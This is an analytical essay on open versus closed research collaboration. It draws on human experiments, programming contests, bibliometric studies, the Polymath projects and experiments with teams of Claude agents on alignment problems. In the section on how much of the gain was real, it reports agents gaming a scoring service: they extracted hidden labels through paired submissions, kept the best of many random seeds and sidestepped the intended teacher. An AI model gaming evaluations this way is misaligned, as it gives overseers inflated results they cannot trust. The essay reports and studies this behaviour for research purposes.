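The study by Nederhand and colleagues is weak evidence against the 2021 result. The difference on the hard version narrowly missed statistical significance, and even that version had only eight students, six rooms and eight constraints. Each group condition had only seven groups of three. Each group gave one joint answer, but the analysis treated all 21 people as separate observations. The study also compared groups with single individuals, not with nominal groups, so the groups' better score on easy tasks may come from having three people.

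Two other experiments point in the same direction, however. In *How Do You Search for the Best Alternative?*, collaborating groups could search more effectively on simple problems, but people working separately did better on complex ones. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020) compared pairs with individuals on a citizen-science classification task whose harder versions required more specialist knowledge. It found that the losses from coordinating can outweigh the gains from working together.

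Difficulty alone doesn't explain why these findings differ, partly because tasks can be difficult in different ways. Room assignment gets harder with more constraints, and three people can keep track of more constraints than one person can. The city maps are hard because many good-looking routes are dead ends, and people who copy early end up in the same dead end. Writing an advertisement is hard because nobody can be sure which version will work.

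In *The Task Space*, whether people could demonstrate that an answer was correct predicted the advantage of groups better than any other feature of the tasks. For example, groups beat the best individual at building words from letters, where anyone can check that a word is real, but not at writing advertisements, although raters judged both tasks to be creative. Groups had one of their lowest scores relative to individuals on a moral reasoning task. They also did relatively better when the work split into separate parts, and worse when people were uncertain whether a solution would succeed.

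In the terms used for research problems, groups did best on checkable tasks, and divisibility also helped. But the experimenters chose existing tasks and asked raters to describe them, rather than varying these features independently, so some other difference between the tasks could explain the results.

A group may not be worthwhile even if it does much better than the best individual. In a task that asked for ways to sort foods into categories, groups of three or six people produced on average 1.6 times as many ideas as the best member of a nominal group, whose members work separately. If people working separately each produce nearly as many ideas as the best of them, and their ideas don't overlap much, pooling their lists would give more ideas than working as a group.

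### Problems without a score

In the TopCoder contest and the city maps, people saw other participants' solutions next to a score, which made selective copying easy. TopCoder entrants most often opened the early programs and the highest-scoring ones. *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* suggests that this selectivity is essential. In its search task, putting people together wasn't enough to make them perform well as a group. Their performance depended mainly on whether they used information about others' payoffs selectively.

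Someone reading 99 ELK proposals has no score to sort them by, and counterexamples can eliminate some but don't rank the rest. Even without scores, people may work less if others can use their ideas, and they may settle early on one approach, perhaps the one with the best-known supporter. Sharing unscored ideas could therefore keep most of the drawbacks of openness that Boudreau and Lakhani measured and lose much of the benefit.

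The experiments are also short, whereas researchers can spend years on a hard theoretical problem. A full trial with a city map lasted at most 14 minutes and 10 seconds, and the average TopCoder entrant worked for 10 to 14 hours over two weeks. The city-map result suggests that researchers should work apart some of the time, but it doesn't show whether they should share their work every day or every six months. Colleagues who work alone for a week and then meet for an hour already have intermittent contact, so the result is perhaps a better argument against a constantly busy chat channel than against open research.

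None of these tasks required participants to come up with a new concept. In the city-map task, every possible answer was an ordering of 25 cities. The TopCoder problem was much closer to real research, yet the experts could describe all 654 programs as combinations of ten techniques. Progress on ELK, by contrast, may depend on somebody finding a usable definition of what it means for a model to know something.

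The finding about effort probably carries over best, because it concerns what people expect to gain from their work rather than the type of problem. But TopCoder's entrants competed for cash and rank. Boudreau and Lakhani point out that people also contribute to open projects to learn, to use the result themselves, or for enjoyment, and that these motives can make up for weaker rewards. A volunteer who joins a mathematics project out of interest may work harder when others can see and answer each step.

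## Controlled experiments with teams of AI agents

Boudreau and Lakhani ran only one contest for each disclosure rule. Experiments on AI agents are cheaper, so a researcher can start several identical teams on the same research problem, change one rule for some teams and see which get further. Two studies from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, do this with alignment problems. In both, the agents are copies of one Claude model that work in parallel and normally read one another's results on a shared forum.

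### Nine agents and two researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave nine agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A small "teacher" model labels training data, with many mistakes, and a larger "student" model learns from those labels. The aim is to find a training method that makes the student much better than its teacher. The problem stands in for people supervising an AI that knows more than they do. In the main experiment, the teacher and student judged which of two chat responses was better.

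The measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the one the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scored 60% and the best possible score were 80%, a student that scored 75% would have a PGR of 0.75. A student that reproduced all its teacher's errors would get 0. Such a student resembles the human simulator in ELK, but here an automatic scorer can detect it because the experimenters have the correct labels. They kept these labels out of the agents' workspaces and let the agents submit predictions to a remote scoring service.

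Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. This is good evidence that agents can make progress on such a problem, but little evidence about whether a team of nine works better than a team of two. The agents worked 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week would have worked 112. The agents could also invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones.

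### Giving each agent a different start

Wen and colleagues also compared two ways of organizing nine agents. They gave each agent in one team a different research direction to start from and gave the other team no directions. The directions were deliberately vague. Examples in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) include using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and giving some training data more weight. The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher PGR, although the undirected team reached almost three times the researchers' score.

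The undirected agents quickly concentrated on a few families of method, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, while the directed agents stayed spread out. Claude sorted each idea into one of eleven families, and Wen and colleagues measured how evenly the agents were spread over them at each step. They used Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of agents working in a given family. For nine agents, it ranges from 0 bits, when all work in the same family, to 3.17 bits, when each works in a different one.

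Kitcher's chemists all choose crystallography because they agree on its prospects, and copies of one model are even more likely to make the same choice. Assigning directions spread the agents across different approaches, as Kitcher's planner would spread the chemists across methods. But there was only one team of each kind, so some of the directed team's lead could be luck.

More detailed guidance seemed to hurt performance. In smaller runs during development, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and agents that started from them did much worse than agents given vague directions. The pool leaned heavily toward self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled did not work. A fixed workflow (propose, plan, write code, test, train) also did worse than no workflow, because it led agents to start full training runs before they had tried an idea in a small test.

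Copying every finding into each agent's workspace also worked better than a searchable database, because agents could come across results they wouldn't have thought to search for.

### How much of the gain was real

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and some raised their scores without finding a better method. An agent extracted correct labels from the scoring service by submitting both possible answers for one example, with its other predictions fixed, and keeping the answer that gave the higher PGR. Agents also retrained with many random seeds (arbitrary starting values) and kept the highest-scoring result. On a set of math problems, one agent ignored the teacher and picked the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right.

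Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected such tricks. But Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Even honest agents chose methods by their score on the test set, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method works on new data. With some retuning, that method had a PGR of 0.94 on math problems and 0.47 on code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on math but worsened performance on code.

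Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, but it gained only 0.5 points, which was within noise. Anthropic's announcement describes this method as the agents' most effective, but its PGR in the original experiment was only 0.78, so it wasn't the method that scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of reading the large model's preferences was too crude. One failed transfer is weak evidence, but it fits the results on code, where methods that relied on features of the original models and data did worse.

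### Five agents on each of ten problems

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, made the score harder to game. Their agents submit a trained model instead of predictions and never see a test example. Another copy of Claude reads the code before each training run. They first released the work in August 2026 under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

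The study covers ten failures of language models, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to improve a small model. Each method they tried got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A method's score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance it closes, combined over several benchmarks. If a method brings no gain on one of the benchmarks, its total score is zero. Methods that clearly damage the model's general abilities don't count.

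Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap, on sycophancy, and 96%, on reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety wrote 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On jailbreaks, for example, the agents closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and benefited from some luck in the scoring. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and the result mostly shows the value of being able to test and revise ideas.

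They also returned to production models, this time having an agent work directly on the large model. In about 60 hours, one Claude Sonnet 5 agent closed 65% of the gap on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the released version. The agent was optimizing for the same audit that produced these figures, so they may overstate how well it did.

### Taking away the forum

Chen and colleagues repeated the work on sycophancy with some parts of the arrangement removed, to find out which parts mattered. They compared the best result among the first 150 scored methods in each version.

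| What the five agents had | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Everything | 23.3% |
| No shared forum or leaderboard | 17.1% |
| No internet, but a literature review prepared in advance | 29.4% |
| No internet and no literature review | 20.7% |

Removing the forum lowered the score by about six points. But each figure comes from a single run, and the scores from repeated runs of the same arrangement differed by more than the gaps in the table. Removing internet access raised the score by about six points, and it's hard to see why that would help, so both changes may be due to chance.

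Other experiments suggest that sharing usually helps. In *AutoScientists* (2026), six agents that shared nothing improved a small language model less than the full system did, although the full system also ran more experiments (71 versus 50). Some of the separate agents found improvements that could not be combined, whereas the calculation in which 200 people pool four insights assumes that the insights will fit together.

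*AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared teams of four agents that wrote fast code for graphics chips. Teams that shared experience did better than teams that worked independently in five of seven comparisons, and teams that shared experience and had specialized research roles did best in all seven. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, both teams shared their findings, and the team whose agents had different assignments also did better.

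Sharing can also affect variety differently among agents than among people. On TopCoder, people who could copy one another's code were more likely to settle on the same approach. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025), the isolated agents converged instead. Almost half of their findings overlapped substantially, whereas agents that could see one another's work had no duplicates among their top 25. Copies of a model lack the differences in training and taste that people working apart bring to a problem, so an agent may need to see what the others have done to do something different.

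Seeing others' work can also lead agents to copy it, as in *The Interaction Tax*. A leaderboard probably encourages this, since it draws everyone's attention to the current best method. Using several models may help less than hoped. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) studied five models and five agent systems and found that they often explored overlapping ideas. On average, the AI-generated ideas covered a 7.5% narrower range than human papers in the same research areas.

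### Why assigned ideas did not help in August

Chen and colleagues report that their agents' performance did not track how broadly the agents explored. During a run, variety stayed roughly flat or declined slightly while the score kept rising. This is weak evidence against variety, because the researchers plot the best score so far, which can never fall. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues add that the agents reached about 80% of the final score in the first quarter of a run, and they call this exploratory phase the productive one. This isn't strong evidence for variety either, because early gains are the easiest in almost any search.

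Their experiments with assigned ideas are more informative. Thirty teams that each started from one researcher's idea did about as well as thirty teams that chose their own direction. They also compared three kinds of team on jailbreaks, with seven runs of each. In the first kind, the agents received no human idea. In the second, all five agents received the same idea, and in the third, each received a different one. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, though the differences were within the margin of error.

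This need not contradict the April result, because the August teams did not stay varied for long. Teams given five different ideas started with 1.9 bits of variety, compared with 1.5 for teams given a shared idea. That advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, or roughly four per agent. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, about what results when 92% of methods belong to one family and 8% to another. The directed team in April, by contrast, stayed varied. The August experiment therefore shows that brief variety doesn't help, but leaves open whether lasting variety would.

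The instructions also differed. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a vague direction and left it to find the ideas. Chen and colleagues gave each agent a complete written method and told it to implement that method faithfully first, then let it abandon the method if something else clearly worked better. The April development runs had already suggested that specific ideas work less well than vague directions, though Claude had written the ideas in those runs.

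The August agents may also have needed less help. Four other agents had surveyed the literature for them before they started, they searched the web again before each proposal, and they were copies of a newer model. On some problems, converging may do little harm because one family of methods is the best available. In the sycophancy runs, 98% of proposals used the same basic approach, so we can't tell from the ordinary runs what the neglected approaches would have achieved.

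Another test suggests that some neglected approaches were worth trying. For sycophancy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another model rated as surprising. The resulting scores matched or beat the ordinary runs. In a separate audit based on open-ended conversations, the surprising method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

The rapid loss of variety seems the most important of these explanations, but chance could also explain much of the disagreement, since the April comparison had only one team on each side. A better test would keep each agent in a different family of methods for the whole run and repeat this with several teams. Vague directions cost almost nothing to provide, while paying researchers to write detailed starting ideas has so far shown no benefit.

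### Problems without an answer key

Both studies depend on problems whose outcomes can be graded. An agent can try a method, get a score without waiting for a person, and use the score to choose the next method, much as agents writing formal proofs can use a proof checker's response. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision for this reason and calls it "unusually well-suited to automation".

An automatic score can still be a poor guide. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on just one benchmark for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the data a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). In the deception runs, the winning method did no better in the conversation audit than a method from the middle of the ranking. They audited only four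 methods for that failure, but the result suggests that more searching can keep raising a score long after it stops improving what people care about.

Deception is also the failure closest to ELK, and the agents closed 82% of the gap on it. The benchmark compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure. For instance, a model might answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra, then change its answer when a user offers a tip for the answer they want. A scorer can detect this because the neutral answer reveals the model's belief, and because people already know the capital of Australia. A scorer has neither advantage in ELK. Chen and colleagues name ELK as a hard-to-supervise task, in contrast to the problems they chose.

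Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automating research could be worse than leaving it to people when the tasks lack clear criteria for success and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. Copies of a model also share weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

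Suppose ten papers support the safety of an AI system and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 10%. Agreement among ten agents working on ELK could be misleading in the same way if they share an assumption.

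Bowkis and colleagues did not test their argument experimentally, and neither Anthropic study tested a team of agents on a problem that lacked an automatic score. If the argument is right, agents may be more useful for finding counterexamples to ELK strategies than for proposing strategies, because a person can often check a counterexample even when nobody can certify a solution.

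## Statistics on teams, contests and secrecy

Unlike the short experiments with people and AI agents, archives of papers, patents and contests cover decades of real work, including problems that took years. Most researchers choose their own teams, however, so an archive can show that small teams write different papers from large ones but not that team size causes the difference.

### The disruption index

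Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They wanted to separate two kinds of influential work. After a *disruptive* paper, later researchers cite it and stop citing the work it built on. After a *developing* paper, they cite both. For any paper, let

- *i* be the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references,
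- *j* be the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references,
- *k* be the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The disruption index is then

*D* = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*)

If 30 later works cite only the paper, 10 cite both the paper and its references, and 60 cite only the references, then *D* = (30 − 10)/100 = 0.2. The index runs from −1, when every later work cites both the paper and its references, to 1, when every later work cites only the paper.

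An earlier version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), found that solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the 5% most cited papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the 5% most disruptive. Teams of ten wrote more highly cited papers but very few highly disruptive ones. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and received recognition later. Wu and colleagues recommended that funders support small teams.

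### Citation habits, missing data and choice of team

The index can fall for reasons unrelated to disruption. If the paper in the example had cited one more source, which 900 further works cite, *k* would rise from 60 to 960 and *D* would fall from 0.2 to 0.02. If 10 of the 30 works counted as citing only the paper also cite that source, *i* and *j* are both 20 and *D* is zero.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that this has happened on a large scale. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Teams grew over the same decades, so team size would correlate with falling disruption even if team size had no effect. To isolate the effect of the number of references, they compared two nearly similar groups of articles in one journal, *PNAS*. The long online-only articles averaged 57 references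 and the ordinary articles 41. The long articles had disruption scores slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for all of the difference.

Petersen and colleagues found that disruption rose slightly with team size in 7.8 million articles when they controlled for references and citations. The difference between teams of 2 and teams of 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations. They also object that Wu and colleagues mostly reported percentiles. Since nearly all papers score close to zero, a tiny change in *D* can move a paper far up or down the ranking.

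The original team attributed the reversal to Petersen and colleagues counting citations for only five years after publication. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, reproduced the positive effect with a five-year window, then showed that it turned negative again with windows of ten years or more. This fits the finding that small teams wait longer for recognition.

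Missing data can produce much larger errors. If a database lists no references for a paper, *j* and *k* are zero, and a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) raised this problem in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* to challenge a different claim, that science as a whole has become less disruptive since the 1950s. They sampled papers with no listed references and found that 93% did have some, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. Such errors are more common for older papers, which also had smaller teams, so the errors could make small teams look disruptive too. The researchers who reported the decline replied in *Nature* in August 2026. They still find a large decline when they use their critics' data and exclusions, according to INSEAD, the business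 school where one of them works.

People also choose their teams, and unusually original researchers may prefer to work alone. Wu and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes, controlling for topic, and nearly two thirds of the effect remained. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a researcher may save her strangest ideas for solo papers and join large teams for routine work.

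Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tested how much the answer depends on these choices. They ran 320 statistical models on 108,322 papers with complete reference data, covering every combination of the main choices on which the two camps differed. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 models and significantly more disruptive in 38. They then kept the 60 models they thought defensible, which compare authors with themselves, control for citation counts and allow at least ten years for citations. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 58 of these models and significantly more disruptive in none.

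The effect was tiny, however. On average, a team of seven scored about 5% of a standard deviation lower than a team of two, while the gap between an author at the 90th percentile of disruptiveness and the median author was 30%. A funder who cares about disruption would apparently gain more by selecting the right people than by adjusting team size.

### The dispute in late 2026

Huang and Xie (2026) reopened the argument in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, a study of 47 million papers with at least five listed references. The original disruption index still fell with team size. But larger teams cite more references, so Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size.

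The deletion may cause some of that rise. If a later work cites a paper and one of its references, deleting that reference can move the work from *j* to *i* and raise the score. Larger teams' papers lose more references, so they get a bigger boost. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion raises scores mechanically and rely only on the direction of the trend, but this uneven boost could affect the direction too.

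They also propose an index, 1D, which computes *D* against one reference at a time and averages the results. It rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. In their test, a randomly chosen Nobel Prize-winning paper scored higher than an ordinary one 98% of the time on 1D, compared with 73% on the original index.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reply in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new index detects important papers rather than disruptive ones. Their example is a 1995 paper reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of very cold matter, made from sodium atoms. The work earned one of its authors a share of a Nobel Prize, but it extended an earlier success with rubidium, and later papers usually cite it with its predecessors. The paper scores −0.55 on the original index and +0.61 on the new one.

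Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100. Even if all 100 works that cite the reference also cite the paper, the paper's score against that reference is (900 − 100)/1,000 = 0.8. A highly cited paper therefore scores high against all its rarely cited references, which usually outnumber the important ones. Of 511 Nobel papers, 107 had negative scores on the original index, and 106 of those had positive scores on the new one.

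This objection seems strong. Wu and colleagues had found that larger teams' papers receive more citations on average, so the new index could rise with team size for that reason alone. But Lin and colleagues support their own view with a narrower finding: among papers with equally long reference lists, those with several authors were more likely than solo papers to be in the bottom 5% of *D*. That supports the 2019 claim that large teams develop existing work, but it doesn't show that small teams write more of the highly disruptive papers.

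Researchers therefore still disagree about even the sign of the average effect, and the regression estimates with the most controls are small, whether positive or negative. What the members know may matter more. *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation* (2026) reports that a team's structural diversity predicted disruption, possibly because such teams combine separate knowledge communities, and that the association was stronger in larger teams. This resembles the simulations in which teams did better when their members' methods covered a wider range.

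### Thousands of programming contests

The study of contests has a better design because chance largely determined who competed against whom. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, analyzed 9,661 contests on 645 problems from TopCoder, where Boudreau and Lakhani later tested disclosure rules. Several hundred programmers would sign up for an event, and the platform split them into virtual rooms of up to 20. Everyone in a division had 75 minutes for the same three problems, but they competed for prizes mainly within their room. From 2004 the platform assigned people to rooms at random, so Boudreau and colleagues could compare larger and smaller contests on the same problem.

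They measured a problem's uncertainty by the number of fields it drew on. Finding the most popular person in a social network, for instance, takes both graph theory and string parsing (extracting information from text). Competitors tend to know the standard approach to a problem from a single field, but when a problem draws on several fields, nobody can be sure which approach will work or who will find it.

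Adding competitors lowered scores at every level, as contest theory predicts, but it lowered the best score less than the rest. On problems from one field, the loss of effort outweighed the benefit of more attempts, but on problems that combined several fields, the extra attempts mattered more and the best score rose. Uncertainty also reduced the loss of effort.

This is some of the best evidence for opening a hard problem to more people, but it covers a narrow range. Rooms held at most 20 people, and extra entrants add much less once a contest has 200. The problems were also uncertain in only a limited sense, because their designers knew that a solution existed and an automatic test could recognize it. The sponsor of an ELK contest doesn't know whether a solution exists and has no automatic test for one.

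### Secrecy orders and a broken exchange

Secrecy is harder to study, since researchers who keep their work private usually leave no record to compare. One exception comes from the Second World War, when the US patent office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications into secrecy, on subjects that included radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) uses the program as a natural experiment, because inventors hadn't chosen secrecy and the office lifted most of the orders at once, at the end of the war.

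The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, but they made it harder for others to build on the inventions and for firms to sell them. Affected firms moved their patenting into other classes of technology and were still doing so in 1960, long after the orders had ended.

*Fact of the Week* (2019), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, reports one effect size from an earlier draft. Secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940. An application from 1940 could stay secret for about five years and one from 1945 for only months, so the extra years of secrecy were associated with about 13% fewer citations. The inventions of 1945 may have differed from those of 1940, so secrecy may not explain the whole gap.

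Citations fell because outsiders could not build on inventions they could not see. The study doesn't show whether the inventors worked better or worse in secret, since they had already made the inventions when the orders came. The orders also blocked their patents. A closed research team chooses its own secrecy and can end it, so it has less reason than these firms to abandon the subject.

In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied how scientists were affected by losing access to foreign research during the First World War and the boycott of German and allied scientists that followed. After the loss, scientists who had relied on the newest research from abroad published less in leading journals, relative to those who had relied on research from home. This is evidence that access to new ideas helps basic science, not only technology. A team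 that closes can still read everything that others publish, but outsiders lose access to its work. If every team closed, they would all lose access to one another's work.

### From averages to one unsolved problem

Archives are most useful to someone who makes the same decision many times. A funder with 10,000 grants could reasonably act on a small average difference, because luck mostly cancels out over that many projects. For a single project, a difference of 5% of a standard deviation is tiny compared with the variation between people, problems and ideas.

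The archives also leave out most failures. Wu and colleagues' comparisons cover only papers with at least one citation. In the database that Huang and Xie used, 39% of solo papers had no citations, compared with 18% of papers by teams of five. Applying those shares to Wu and colleagues' data and counting uncited papers as failures would shrink the solo author's 72% advantage in highly disruptive papers to about 28%. This correction is rough because many uncited solo entries are editorials or similar pieces. Projects that never led to a paper are missing altogether, and they may be most of the attempts on an unsolved problem.

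The archives also don't show how a team compares with the same people working separately. Five people working alone may write five papers while a team of five writes one, or the team may finish its paper in a fifth of the time one person would need. A list of authors doesn't show how many hours anybody worked or how open the work was. For example, a Polymath paper with dozens of contributors has one pseudonym as its author, so a database would probably count it as a solo paper.

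ELK also belongs to a field that these data cover badly. Wu and colleagues found their pattern in about 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, because the database held only journal articles. About 95% of Leibel and Bornmann's sample came from the natural sciences and medicine. Much alignment research appears in conference papers, online reports and blog posts. There is also no archive of which past problems, like ELK, lacked a definition of their central term when work on them began.

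## The Polymath projects, 2009 onward

Participants in the Polymath projects worked in public, so their failed attempts are still online alongside the successful ones, whereas archives of published papers leave out most failures. The sixteen numbered projects, begun between 2009 and 2018, are too few to support statistical conclusions, but they show in detail how open groups have worked on problems that can take years.

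### Gowers's rules

Gowers's 2009 essay gave three reasons why having many people work on a problem might help. A large group is more likely to get lucky, it knows more, and its members can specialize, each doing mostly what suits them. Some mathematicians like to throw out ideas, while others prefer to criticize them, work out details or turn a muddle into a clear picture.

He wrote twelve ground rules, which grew to fifteen before the first project began. He invited half-formed thoughts, asked for one idea per comment, and wanted technical work to wait until it was clearly necessary. *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* quotes his hope for a solution "with no single individual having to think all that hard". He also asked people not to post anything that required them to go away and calculate on paper. Participants treated this as a guideline, not a strict rule, according to Barany (2010),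 in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*.

The Polymath rules come close to requiring constant contact. When Bernstein and colleagues had small groups search for short routes on city maps, the groups in constant contact did worst. *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, by Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, suggests that rapid posting, which was meant to make the projects accessible, may have made the collaboration less natural, because mathematicians more often think alone for long periods.

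An article in *Nature*, excerpted in Open Access News (2009), explains why participants share the pseudonym D.H.J. Polymath. Any fixed bar for authorship would cause arguments or discourage people from joining, while the open record lets readers see who contributed what.

### Polymath1

For the first project, Gowers chose a theorem that mathematicians already knew to be true. The density Hales–Jewett theorem concerns strings of length *n* over an alphabet such as {1, 2, 3}. A *line* is the set of strings you get from a template such as 1x3x by replacing every x with 1, then 2, then 3. This template gives 1131, 1232 and 1333. The theorem guarantees that if you select a fixed fraction of the 3ⁿ strings, however small, your selection contains a complete line once *n* is large enough. It also holds for larger alphabets.

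The known proof used ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behavior of changing systems, and Gowers wanted a purely combinatorial one. His modest goal was for the group either to prove the three-letter case by one approach he had in mind or to explain why that approach was unlikely to work.

He opened the discussion on February 1, 2009, and nobody commented for seven hours. Then Jozsef Solymosi, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, suggested an easier variant of the problem. Within twenty minutes, Jason Dyer, a high-school teacher in Arizona, and Terence Tao had added thoughts. In *update on the polymath project*, Nielsen counted nearly 300 substantive comments from about 14 people in the first week.

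Keeping the discussion readable took a lot of work, because a blog shows comments by time rather than by topic, and more than twenty arrived each day. Participants numbered the comments, voted on how to arrange them, and divided the discussion between Gowers's blog and Tao's. According to Aron's *How to build the global mathematics brain* (2011), Gowers or Tao summarized a thread after every 100 comments or so. Barany thinks their running assessments largely solved the problem of picking out productive ideas and strongly shaped the course of the research. These assessments may have mattered more than the two men's own ideas, since a group gains little from having more ideas if it can't recognize the good ones.

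On March 10 Gowers announced that the problem was "probably solved". Nielsen (2009) notes in *The Polymath project* that the group had gone beyond its goal, proving the full theorem by a different approach from the one Gowers had suggested. Tim Austin, who had followed the discussion, soon released another proof and cited the project as crucial to it. The formal write-up took closer to six months than six weeks, according to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a retrospective on the eighth project.

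A few days into Polymath1, Gowers wrote that "this process is to normal research as driving is to pushing a car". But the project had no comparison group, so nobody knows how long Gowers and Tao, both Fields Medalists who work in this area, would have taken without the other participants.

### Sixteen projects and their outcomes

The Polymath wiki lists every numbered project, including those that went nowhere.

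| Project | Begun | Problem | Outcome for the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2009 | New proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem | Succeeded |
| 2 | 2009 | Whether "explicitly defined" Banach spaces must contain certain classical spaces | No answer, despite an attempted relaunch |
| 3 | 2010 | Polynomial Hirsch conjecture, on paths along the edges of polyhedra | No answer |
| 4 | 2009 | Finding large primes quickly without random choices | Partial result, main aim not reached |
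| 5 | 2010 | Erdős discrepancy problem | Unfinished, but useful to a later proof |
| 6 | 2011 | Better bounds for Roth's theorem, on evenly spaced numbers | No answer |
| 7 | 2012 | Hot spots conjecture for acute triangles, on how heat spreads | Stalled, but another paper used some of the ideas |
| 8 | 2013 | Smaller gaps between primes | Large improvements |
| 9 | 2013 | Complexity bounds through a theorem about infinite games | No answer |
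| 10 | 2015 | Better bounds for the sunflower lemma, on overlapping sets | No answer |
| 11 | 2016 | Frankl's union-closed conjecture, also on overlapping sets | Ended after a year without a proof |
| 12 | 2017 | Rota's basis conjecture, on rearranging bases of vector spaces | No proof |
| 13 | 2017 | How often random dice beat one another in a circle | Proof for one natural model |
| 14 | 2017 | Homogeneous norms on groups | Solved in six days |
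| 15 | 2018 | Upper bound on the de Bruijn–Newman constant | Lowered from 0.5 to 0.22 |
| 16 | 2018 | Simpler proof that coloring the plane takes at least five colors | Much smaller examples |

Five projects reached their goal or made clear progress toward it, two reached part of it, and Polymath5 contributed to someone else's success. The other eight ended without an answer.

This looks like a good record for hard problems, but it depends heavily on what the groups attempted. Polymath1 looked for a new proof of a known theorem. Polymath8, 15 and 16 improved existing results. Five projects (3, 5, 7, 11 and 12) tried to settle famous open questions, and none succeeded. Small teams usually fail at famous questions too, but they rarely document their failed attempts, so nobody has a failure rate to compare this with.

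Some of the stalled projects had started with as much activity as the successful ones. According to Polymath's retrospective, the first promising ideas met obstacles that seemed impossible to overcome, and attention then fell too low to sustain the work. It's hard to tell from this whether more people would have helped, because participants may have left because the ideas had run out.

Polymath5 ended without a proof, but its work helped solve the problem later. The project studied a question Erdős asked about infinite sequences of +1s and −1s. For any step *d*, one can add up the terms at positions *d*, 2*d*, 3*d* and so on, up to some stopping point. Erdős asked whether every sequence has such sums arbitrarily far from zero. The group reduced this to a question about multiplicative sequences, in which the term at position *mn* is the product of the terms at *m* and *n*. Activity had ceased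 by the end of 2012. In 2015 Uwe Stroinski, a reader of Tao's blog, pointed out that the problem resembled Tao's new work on multiplicative functions. Tao then used the group's reduction to prove that the sums are always unbounded. He had taken part in Polymath5, so he might have remembered the reduction even if the project had been private, but Stroinski's comment depended on the discussion being public.

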